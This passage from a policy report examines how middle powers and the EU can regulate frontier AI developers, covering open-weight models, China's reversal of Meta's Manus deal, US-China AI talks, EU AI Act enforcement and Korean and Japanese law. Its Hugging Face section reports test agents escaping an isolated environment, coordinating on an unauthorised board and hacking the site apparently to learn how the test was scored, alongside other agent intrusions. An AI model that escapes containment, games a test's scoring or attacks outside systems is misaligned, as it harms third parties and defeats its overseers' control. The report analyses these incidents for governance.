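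Blocking the app does not affect downloaded copies of the model, and an order to the developer does little more, because nobody can recall those copies. People who hold copies can often lawfully pass them on. DeepSeek released its V4 models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them. The developer can fix a fault in the next version, but it cannot make anyone install that version.

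A middle power can still regulate the people who run the model within its borders. The largest models need expensive servers, so many users rent access from a cloud company, and a government can require that company to test the model, keep logs or refuse certain customers. It can also impose duties on a hospital or bank that runs its own copy. Smaller versions fit on an ordinary laptop, and enforcement then means catching individuals after they have done something illegal.

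Local hosts can check how a model behaves, but they know little about how the developer made it. ORF Middle East points out that developers of open-weight models keep their training data and methods private, so a licence to use the weights does not rule out a hidden backdoor. A regulator with questions about training still has to ask the developer, as the EU does through its requests for information.

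The gap matters more as these models spread. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites figures from Fortune that Chinese open models made up 41 percent of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. ORF Middle East reports that Chinese models handled over 45 percent of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, by April 2026, up from under 2 percent in October 2024. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers looking for a good price, so its figure overstates the Chinese share of the whole market. Both figures suggest that a policy aimed only at apps would miss much of the use of Chinese models.

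No one can hold back an open-weight model once it is released, and until then, if the model is on machines in China, only the Chinese government can intervene.

### How Beijing followed Manus to Singapore

A case from April 2026 shows how far Beijing will go when it cares about the outcome. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect created Manus, which makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research with little supervision. After the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in 2025, Manus closed its offices in China, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). In December Meta agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion.

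Several Chinese agencies began examining Meta's acquisition of Manus in January, and in March the authorities barred two of the startup's co-founders from leaving China, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. By then Meta had completed the purchase and built Manus's technology into some of its products. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to cancel the acquisition.

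The commission used China's security review of foreign investment, which it had never before applied to undo a completed cross-border AI deal, according to ORF Middle East. Small's (2026) *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* reports that the investigation had also looked at possible breaches of export control and technology transfer law. The commission's grounds for claiming authority over a Singaporean company are less clear, because it published only a brief statement. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* explains the claim by the technology's origin in China, and cites a report that development teams were still working in Beijing and Wuhan when Meta bought the company. That report is hard to reconcile with China Money Network's account of closed offices. If Manus had left China, Beijing was claiming authority over technology because it had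 once been developed there.

The order worked, whatever the legal theory behind it. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that by June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and would delete user data generated since 29 December 2025. Customers around the world lost some of their work because of a Chinese order about a sale between an American company and a Singaporean one.

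Beijing could enforce its order without sending inspectors to Singapore because two founders were in China and could not leave. Meta also sells billions of dollars of advertising a year to Chinese businesses, which probably gave Beijing further leverage, though Meta has not said why it complied. Someone briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that unwinding a finished deal is hard and that the order was mainly a warning to others and a bargaining chip for the next summit with Trump. Duncan Clark, a consultant who advised Alibaba in its early days, told CNBC that founders now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China".

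Beijing could clearly make a Chinese developer act on a model used abroad, since it made Manus comply with an order even after the company had moved its headquarters. But it acted to keep technology and talent from a rival, and nobody claims that the order made Manus's agent safer. A middle power that hopes to gain a home state's powers over Chinese start-ups by attracting them also has to account for China keeping some of those powers.

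### The incident channel and the AI dialogue

Together, the Chinese and American governments could reach nearly every frontier developer, and they have begun talks on AI. Their first meeting, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that when the Americans raised the danger of runaway AI, the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two presidents still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then let the talks lapse until Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

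Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a new AI dialogue in September, days before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. It took place within the two countries' regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of the visit, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue, with another exchange in November, and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical apart from the American name for the technology.

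These texts don't commit either side to restrain a developer or define what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need technical staff to handle the reports and a threshold for passing them to each other. He expects one likely trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in the other country.

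On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the talks have come to what middle powers want. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the 19th, and Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account mentions keeping AI under human control but does not mention military limits. The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported from Taiwan.

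Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, a dispute over tariffs or chips could end it. The trade truce runs out in January 2027, and in the week of the Shenzhen meeting China threatened to retaliate against the new American limits on computing power.

### What a deal would do for everyone else

No third country takes part in the dialogue or has a right to hear what passes through the channel. According to VOA, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal there. A similar break-in in China would be the kind of event that Triolo thinks the channel is for, but Australia would have to rely on the company or on American goodwill.

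Even so, there is a good case that a deal between the two home states would help middle powers more than anything they could achieve themselves. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. For open-weight models, only duties that apply before release can work for everybody. A common rule would also weaken the main American excuse for not having one. Kumari explains that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. If Chinese companies had to pass the same tests, a hospital in Seoul would be safer whichever country's model it used, although South Korea would have had no vote on the tests.

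The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), published in India, makes the opposite case. It objects that a private channel between two powers verifies nothing and includes nobody else. It contrasts this channel with a September appeal by leaders from 20 countries and the EU for mandatory testing and shared incident reports. Neither Washington nor Beijing signed the appeal. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit* interprets the summit as a sign that neither power intends to slow down and that Europe has no part in the conversation.

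The worry about rule-taking is well founded where the two governments' priorities differ from other people's. China's assessments give most weight to political content, and the American test for covered models measures only cyber capabilities. A joint standard based on these would probably not cover bad medical advice in Korean or the privacy of Italian users. Interests overlap much more on cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a rule made without the middle powers would still be far better for them than no rule.

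But such a rule is some way off. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. So middle powers have reason to press for smaller commitments in the meantime, such as a promise from both governments to warn third countries about incidents that affect them, or publication of any testing practices the two exchange.

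Middle powers may find Beijing easier to approach than Washington. Asked whether China's dialogue with the United States was enough for global governance, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has proposed a series of international AI initiatives since 2023 and has founded a World AI Cooperation Organisation, but none of this has yet imposed an obligation on DeepSeek or Alibaba.

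Middle powers that ask Beijing for help may strain their relations with Washington. Qi and Yin (2026), in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, cite a Reuters report on a draft American letter warning dozens of countries that they cannot join both China's AI framework and an American-led coalition. Bilateral talks with Beijing seem safe so far. Days after signing an American-sponsored declaration on AI supply chains in November, Australia agreed with Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI safety and governance, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. Australian officials could use it to ask for a check on Chinese open-weight models before their release, the one thing that no host state can arrange for itself.

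## The EU's conditions for selling models in its market

The European Union can decide without US or Chinese help which AI models companies may sell to its 450 million people. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places certain duties on any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, test models, fine developers and have a model taken off the market.

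These powers are strongest over models that Europeans can already use. They are much less certain over models still in testing, which is when the most alarming AI incidents of summer 2026 happened.

### Which developers and models the Act covers

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act applies the rules for general-purpose models to every provider that places one on the EU market. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the market, whether or not the model is free. The European Commission explains in its guidance that the rules apply wherever the provider is located.

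Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A restricted release probably counts. Anthropic, for instance, was supplying Claude Mythos Preview for use in the EU once it admitted partners in France and Germany. A developer that keeps a model out of the EU altogether has no duties for it.

The stricter duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, so the EU rules cover more models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert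 from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission says a model's autonomy and ability to use other software can be decisive.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Developers book computing power for large training runs well in advance, so the Commission can receive the notice before training ends. This is one of the few cases in which a host state learns about a model before anyone outside the company has used it.

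The EU's rules for models have applied since August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply (EU Reporter, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). This exception matters less each month because developers often replace their leading models.

### What a developer has to do

Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation on its model and to tell companies that build products on it what the model can and cannot do. Providers must also have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of open-weight models under a free licence can be exempt from the first two duties, but not if the model has systemic risk. DeepSeek therefore can't avoid documenting a model above the systemic-risk threshold by giving the weights away.

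Article 54 of the AI Act requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it places a model on the market. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the Commission a contact in the Union. Italy's data protection authority had no such contact when the companies behind DeepSeek told it that they did not operate in Italy. But even with a representative in the Union, a developer's money and engineers may still be in the United States or China.

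Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- The developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce the systemic risks that the model could cause in the Union.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- It must protect the model, and the buildings and machines it runs on, against attackers.

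The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This list is much broader than the American test for covered models, which looks at cyber capabilities. But Article 55 sets no pass mark, unlike the Chinese standard, which sets one for political content. A developer must show that it looked for and reduced biological weapons risks, for example, but the law does not specify how much risk may remain.

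### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in some of this detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, and its chapter on safety and security applies to those whose models have systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and others must do so in some other way.

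Under the safety chapter, each developer writes a framework that defines which levels of risk it considers unacceptable, and sends the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. The chapter generally expects outside evaluators to test the model too. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. California allows 15 days for most critical incidents.

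Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published that August.

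The Commission has promised a lighter burden to companies that sign the Code and told other developers to expect more questions. Signing also affects what the Commission can require. The detailed commitment to testing by outside experts is in the Code, and Article 55 of the Act doesn't mention outside testers, though Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has described such testing as an obligation under the Act. Meta, which didn't sign, could therefore argue that tests by its own staff are enough.

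### What the Commission can demand

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool, with formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

Under Article 91, the Commission may request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

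If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without first finding fault with any documents. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators can ask for the same access as the company's own employees. They can also make the company stop logging their work, so that it can't see which tests they run and prepare the model for those tests.

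American law could prevent companies from meeting the EU's conditions. Under the export controls of June 2026, a Commission official with a valid demand for access to Fable 5 would have counted as a foreign national, so Anthropic could have faced an EU fine for obeying an American order. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of negotiations before it could test Mythos, according to La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, and an EU official expects the same problem to recur.

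Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission "may request" that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. A recall would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

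The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie breach of the Act. This is the EU's closest equivalent to the American letter that stopped Fable 5 in an evening, although that letter did not require such a breach.

The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, gives the AI Office added powers over some finished AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. For these systems, it can inspect premises and interview people, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles. An inspection in San Francisco would still need American consent.

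### How large a fine could be

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The 7 percent maximum that some press reports mention is for practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring. The provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

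OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion, Sherwood News reported. Three percent of $20 billion is $600 million, but the ceiling for a fine in 2026 is probably lower. Annualised revenue scales up a recent period's income to a full year, and OpenAI was growing fast, so its actual revenue for 2025 was lower. The figure also comes from the company rather than audited accounts. A fine in 2027 would depend on turnover in 2026 and could be much larger.

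For comparison, the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, as Soares reports. A maximum fine would hurt OpenAI, but the company could afford it. Losing its European customers would probably cost more over time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in what was supposed to be a closed environment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked.

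Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests going back to April.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Incident reporting should work this way once a developer knows what has happened. But a developer can't report an attack it hasn't noticed, and a deadline that runs from discovery gives it little reason to look harder for attacks.

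### The first requests for information

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect about three weeks after the attack. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates their first use to 24 August, while Mondaq dates it to 29 August. The later date must be wrong, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that companies had already received requests for information. Mätzler is also well placed to know, since his firm represents model providers in the EU.

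The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, a company may leave a simple request unanswered and has to reply only if the Commission issues a formal decision. Mondaq describes a similar distinction in the AI Act's rules for some AI systems. For models, however, Article 91 makes no such distinction. It obliges the provider to supply what the Commission asks for, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to do so. A developer that ignored one of the letters would therefore have risked a fine even without a formal decision, though no court has yet ruled on the point.

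A Commission spokesman told Borak that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The Commission did not publish their names, but the news site Arab48 reports that some were Chinese. According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of questions. The first, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor talked informally with the AI Office. The second, about security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. If that is right, the large total mostly reflects missing paperwork, and far fewer companies had to explain how they contain dangerous models.

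The security questions covered whether models ran in environments they could not break out of, how outside experts had tested them and how the developer monitored their use after release. OpenAI and Anthropic received the questions after the AI Office found that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping control and whether people can still monitor the newest ones.

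On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen explained the new questions to journalists in Lisbon the following week. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* also quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The Commission relies mainly on what developers report. If developers can't see what their agents do, stricter reporting rules won't help much unless the Commission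 can also make them monitor the agents better.

In Lisbon, Virkkunen said that a formal investigation could still follow, although some reports in October said the Commission was "investigating" the two companies. By early December, the Commission had not announced any model evaluations, orders to developers or fines under these rules.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The attack on Hugging Face is a hard case for the Act because the Act's rules for models depend on a model being on the market, and nobody had offered the agents involved to a customer. If developers' duties begin only at release, the Act gave the EU no authority over how OpenAI contained the test.

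The Act's text strongly supports that narrow view. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point from the whole Act. According to Constantin, lawyers made the same argument about the OpenAI and Anthropic cases in October.

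Some of the law's supporters also read it this way. In September, Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, and three other members complained that it does not cover research or tests and so leaves Europeans exposed to dangerous experiments. Benifei's view carries weight because he helped write the Act, but he has a reason to emphasise the gap because he wants Parliament to close it.

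The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told the news agency AFP that the Act can apply to any provider from the testing phase if a loss of control has consequences in the EU's internal market, for instance through a cyberattack. Virkkunen has also said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Regnier's argument is close to the effects principle in international law, but that principle only determines what the EU may legislate. Whether the AI Act covers tests depends on its wording, and the AFP report does not mention an article of the Act that supports Regnier's view.

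Several parts of the Act could help him. Under Article 2(8), the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents' test did reach the real world. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had intended to keep the agents in a closed environment.

Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the duties should not apply to a developer's own model if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and the use does not affect people's rights. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat internal use that fails these conditions as placing a model on the market. This could matter a great deal for companies whose unreleased models write much of the code for their products. It is less helpful for applying the duties to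 safety tests, because Article 2(8) explicitly exempts testing and a recital cannot override an article.

The Commission's best argument is that once one version of a model is on the EU market, the duty to assess and reduce risk applies throughout the model's life. The guidelines treat that life as starting with the main training run, and count later versions that the developer builds from that run as the same model. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public two days before the attack. If one of the two models behind the agents belonged to that family, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the test took place before any version was on the market. Anthropic's case looks clearer because it also supplied customers with two of the three models in its incidents, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, though some of the tests may have taken place before the models' release.

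So the Commission has a good case when a developer tests a model that it already sells in the EU, but a weak one when the model has never left the company. A court would have to settle the cases in between. Even without winning this argument, the Commission can ask questions through the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models with systemic risk on the EU market and must protect them against theft and misuse. The AI Office can ask how they do so, and their answers will usually cover the same laboratories, staff and test environments that they use for unreleased models.

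The harder problem is a developer that keeps its best model to itself for months, using it to do research or write software. Virkkunen has said that a company that thinks its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to the Swiss finance site cash.ch. That is sensible advice for a dangerous chatbot, but keeping an agent off the market doesn't protect outsiders if the agent can escape its test environment. It also takes the model out of the part of the law that is easiest to enforce. The Commission would know that such a model existed only if the developer considered itself a future provider and notified the Commission under Article 52.

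### Whether enforcement is too weak or too early

Many of the Commission's critics want it to use its powers faster. In November The Future Society and other campaign groups, with researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders asking that the Commission move beyond questions to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for instance about how much computing power a company used. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology firms, complained in July that Europe had responded to the first autonomous intrusion on record with "silence".

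Benifei is concerned about whether the AI Office can do the job. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). At the end of July, the Commission announced 38 more staff for the office, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Even so, a full evaluation of one frontier model would occupy much of the safety team, and the developer might release a successor before the team had finished.

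Benifei and his three colleagues also regret that the EU dropped its planned law on developers' liability for damage. Under such a law, a company attacked by an AI agent could have sued the developer without waiting for the EU to act. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also supports a liability law, but told AFP that the EU can already use its cybersecurity and data protection rules.

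Most of those who think the EU is moving too early are in industry. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to delay the Act's main duties for two years because the guidance was late and the rules were unclear. The complaint about late guidance was fair at the time, since the Code appeared only three weeks before the model rules began to apply. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 at the earliest, but it did not postpone the rules for models. By August 2026 model developers had had the Code for a year, and most of the leading American ones had signed it.

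Objections to the new powers are now narrower. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, argues that people will ignore labels on AI-generated content as easily as they ignore cookie banners, but this objection doesn't concern model safety. The lawyers' argument about testing is more serious, because a developer could use it to resist a fine. President Trump's threats over EU fines on American companies give the Commission another reason to be careful.

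The critics who call enforcement too weak have the stronger legal argument. Article 92 already allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, and agents that break into another company are about as clear a sign of such a risk as a regulator could expect. The Office doesn't have to wait for another round of answers. But the Commission has good reason to choose its first case carefully. The developer would probably go to court, and if the case were about a model that had never been on sale, the judges might adopt the narrow reading of the Act for every developer. Evaluating a model that Europeans already use would avoid that legal risk and still let officials ask how the company tests its next one.

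Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that signed an earlier appeal for active enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Six months from 2 August 2026 is early February 2027.

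## What single middle powers can do under their own law

South Korea, Australia and Canada have much smaller markets than the EU, so a developer would lose less if they shut it out. But each has regulators, courts and a parliament. Several middle powers have used these against American AI companies, often under laws that were not written for frontier models. They have obtained explanations, apologies and some new procedures, but the companies could later withdraw almost all of these.

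### What twenty middle powers have written down

Schwab and colleagues have made the most detailed survey of such laws. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched the statutes, guidelines, strategies and draft bills of twenty middle powers, including the EU, for rules on general-purpose AI. They found 101 documents that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or addressed a risk particular to such models. They entered each relevant section as a separate provision and noted who had to act, at what stage and with what legal force. They recorded that a jurisdiction had no rule only after a complete search, which an outside expert then checked.

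They looked for rules in four areas:

- **Systemic risk assessment** means looking for dangers to a whole society or sector. Sixteen jurisdictions have a provision on it, but 46 percent of the provisions give the job to a public authority rather than a company.
- **Evaluation and verification** means testing a model or checking claims about it. The survey found 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and only six are in binding law.
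- **Prohibitions and monitoring** covers bans and the means of noticing a breach. Of 127 bans, 90 concern how people use AI and 24 concern what a model is able to do. More than half name no way of detecting a breach.
- **Serious incident reporting** means telling an authority after serious harm. Ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Only three provisions anywhere set both a deadline and a penalty. Two of these are EU law, and the third applies to Brazil's courts.

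The survey found 382 provisions, of which 85 (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil together have more than half of those 85, and ten jurisdictions have none. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in every area, counting EU law for France and Germany, but only five have more than one in each.

Much of the binding law also does not apply to the companies that build models. Britain has twelve binding provisions, all in statutes on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on model developers. Some of Brazil's provisions apply to judges who use AI or people who distribute synthetic campaign material.

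Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but in their results they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as such a requirement. That article asks companies offering certain sensitive AI services to try to have them certified in advance. Because this duty is weak, the abstract is more accurate.

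The survey can't show what happens in practice, because the researchers did not check whether companies file reports or whether regulators act on them. A high count may only mean that a government publishes a lot. The researchers based their criteria partly on the EU AI Act, which they acknowledge helps the EU score well. They did not choose the twenty jurisdictions at random, so the percentages do not describe middle powers in general. Nobody on the team read Korean, German, Arabic or Hebrew well, so they relied on AI-assisted translation with expert checks for documents in those languages.

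The survey also leaves out court rulings, companies' voluntary promises and general laws that do not single out this kind of AI. It therefore omits most of what Australia, Canada and Italy have used against OpenAI.

Most of the rules in the survey apply to organisations that use AI, such as banks, ministries and online platforms. Leicht, whose definition of a middle power the researchers adapted, thinks these countries should concentrate on rules for how people deploy models, because they can enforce those rules. Financial supervision supports his view. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects banks to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. This is only guidance, but a bank that ignores it could lose its licence.

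South Korea could treat the hospital in Seoul in much the same way. But rules for users are little help when nobody in the country is using the model. Australia had this problem in June 2026, when an agent that OpenAI was running for its own purposes broke into a government website.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction outside the EU with binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI. Article 4 extends the act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so it can cover a company with no office or server in the country. An official of the science ministry, which enforces the act, told a meeting in January that companies could not escape it by moving abroad, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 시행 보름 앞으로…업계 '준비 부족' 토로*.

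To have someone to deal with, the act requires large foreign AI companies without an address or office in South Korea to appoint a domestic representative. *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (이, 2026), a column by the lawyer Lee Su-kyung, explains that a company must do so if it meets any of four conditions:

- It had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year.
- Its AI services brought in at least 10 billion won (about $6.8 million) in that year.
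- It averaged at least a million Korean users a day in the last three months of that year.
- It has already received a fine for disobeying an order under the act.

The representative gives the ministry the results of any safety measures the act requires. It also helps keep the required documents accurate and can ask the ministry whether a service counts as "high-impact", a category for uses such as medicine, hiring and lending. If the representative breaks the law in doing this work, the company is liable as if it had broken the law itself.

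Before the act took effect, Korean companies worried that representatives would do little more than pass messages to head offices abroad, as *쿠팡처럼 외국 빅테크만 빠져나갈라… AI기본법 역차별 우려* (곽, 2026) reported. Lee disagrees because the representative must check documents and answer for them on the company's behalf. By 7 August, however, only Anthropic had registered a representative, according to *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026). The ministry already had working contacts with other foreign developers and planned to press them to register.

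In January, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) named OpenAI and Google as companies that met the criteria. A developer with an office in Seoul could argue that it doesn't need a representative, but the ministry could then contact or inspect that office.

The act's duties on advanced models apply to very few companies, if any. A company must identify, assess and reduce a model's risks only if the model took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, uses state-of-the-art technology and poses a risk of broad harm to people's lives, safety or basic rights. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is a tenth as high, so the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would normally have to carry out adversarial testing under EU law but would have none of these safety duties in South Korea.

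When the act took effect, the government believed no existing model met the criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. If officials still believe this, the part of the act closest to frontier safety does not apply to any company.

The largest fine under the act is 30 million won, or about $21,000. The fine for failing to appoint a representative is 20 million won, even for repeat offences. At its reported 2025 revenue rate of over $20 billion a year, OpenAI would take in enough to pay the maximum Korean fine in about 33 seconds. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of annual revenue would be more than 28,000 times as large. A fixed maximum is also a far heavier burden for a Korean start-up than for OpenAI.

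The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). For a company with millions of paying Korean users, a suspension would cost much more than the fine. However, the ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year. The law firm Shin & Kim says the period covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines, so routine enforcement won't begin before 22 January 2027.

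IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry defends the delay by saying that companies needed time to understand the act, and many Korean start-ups agreed. But the delay benefits OpenAI and Google just as much, even though their legal departments don't need a year to understand a new statute.

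Even full enforcement of the act would leave a gap in how it covers AI agents. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported that critics at an event in Seoul on 16 November said the act lacks procedures for deciding who is liable, and for compensating victims, when an AI acts on its own and causes harm. The act also creates no channel for reporting serious incidents, and financial companies have one only under voluntary guidelines. In the summer the government was consulting on a further rule for the most powerful models. Schwab and colleagues think the rule may close part of this gap.

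### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, has no fines and gives the government no power to suspend a company's service. The act is mostly about helping the country develop and use AI. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI in their products and services to cooperate with government measures. Under Article 16, the government analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and can give the companies involved guidance and advice. Officials have said that in serious cases they could publish a company's name.

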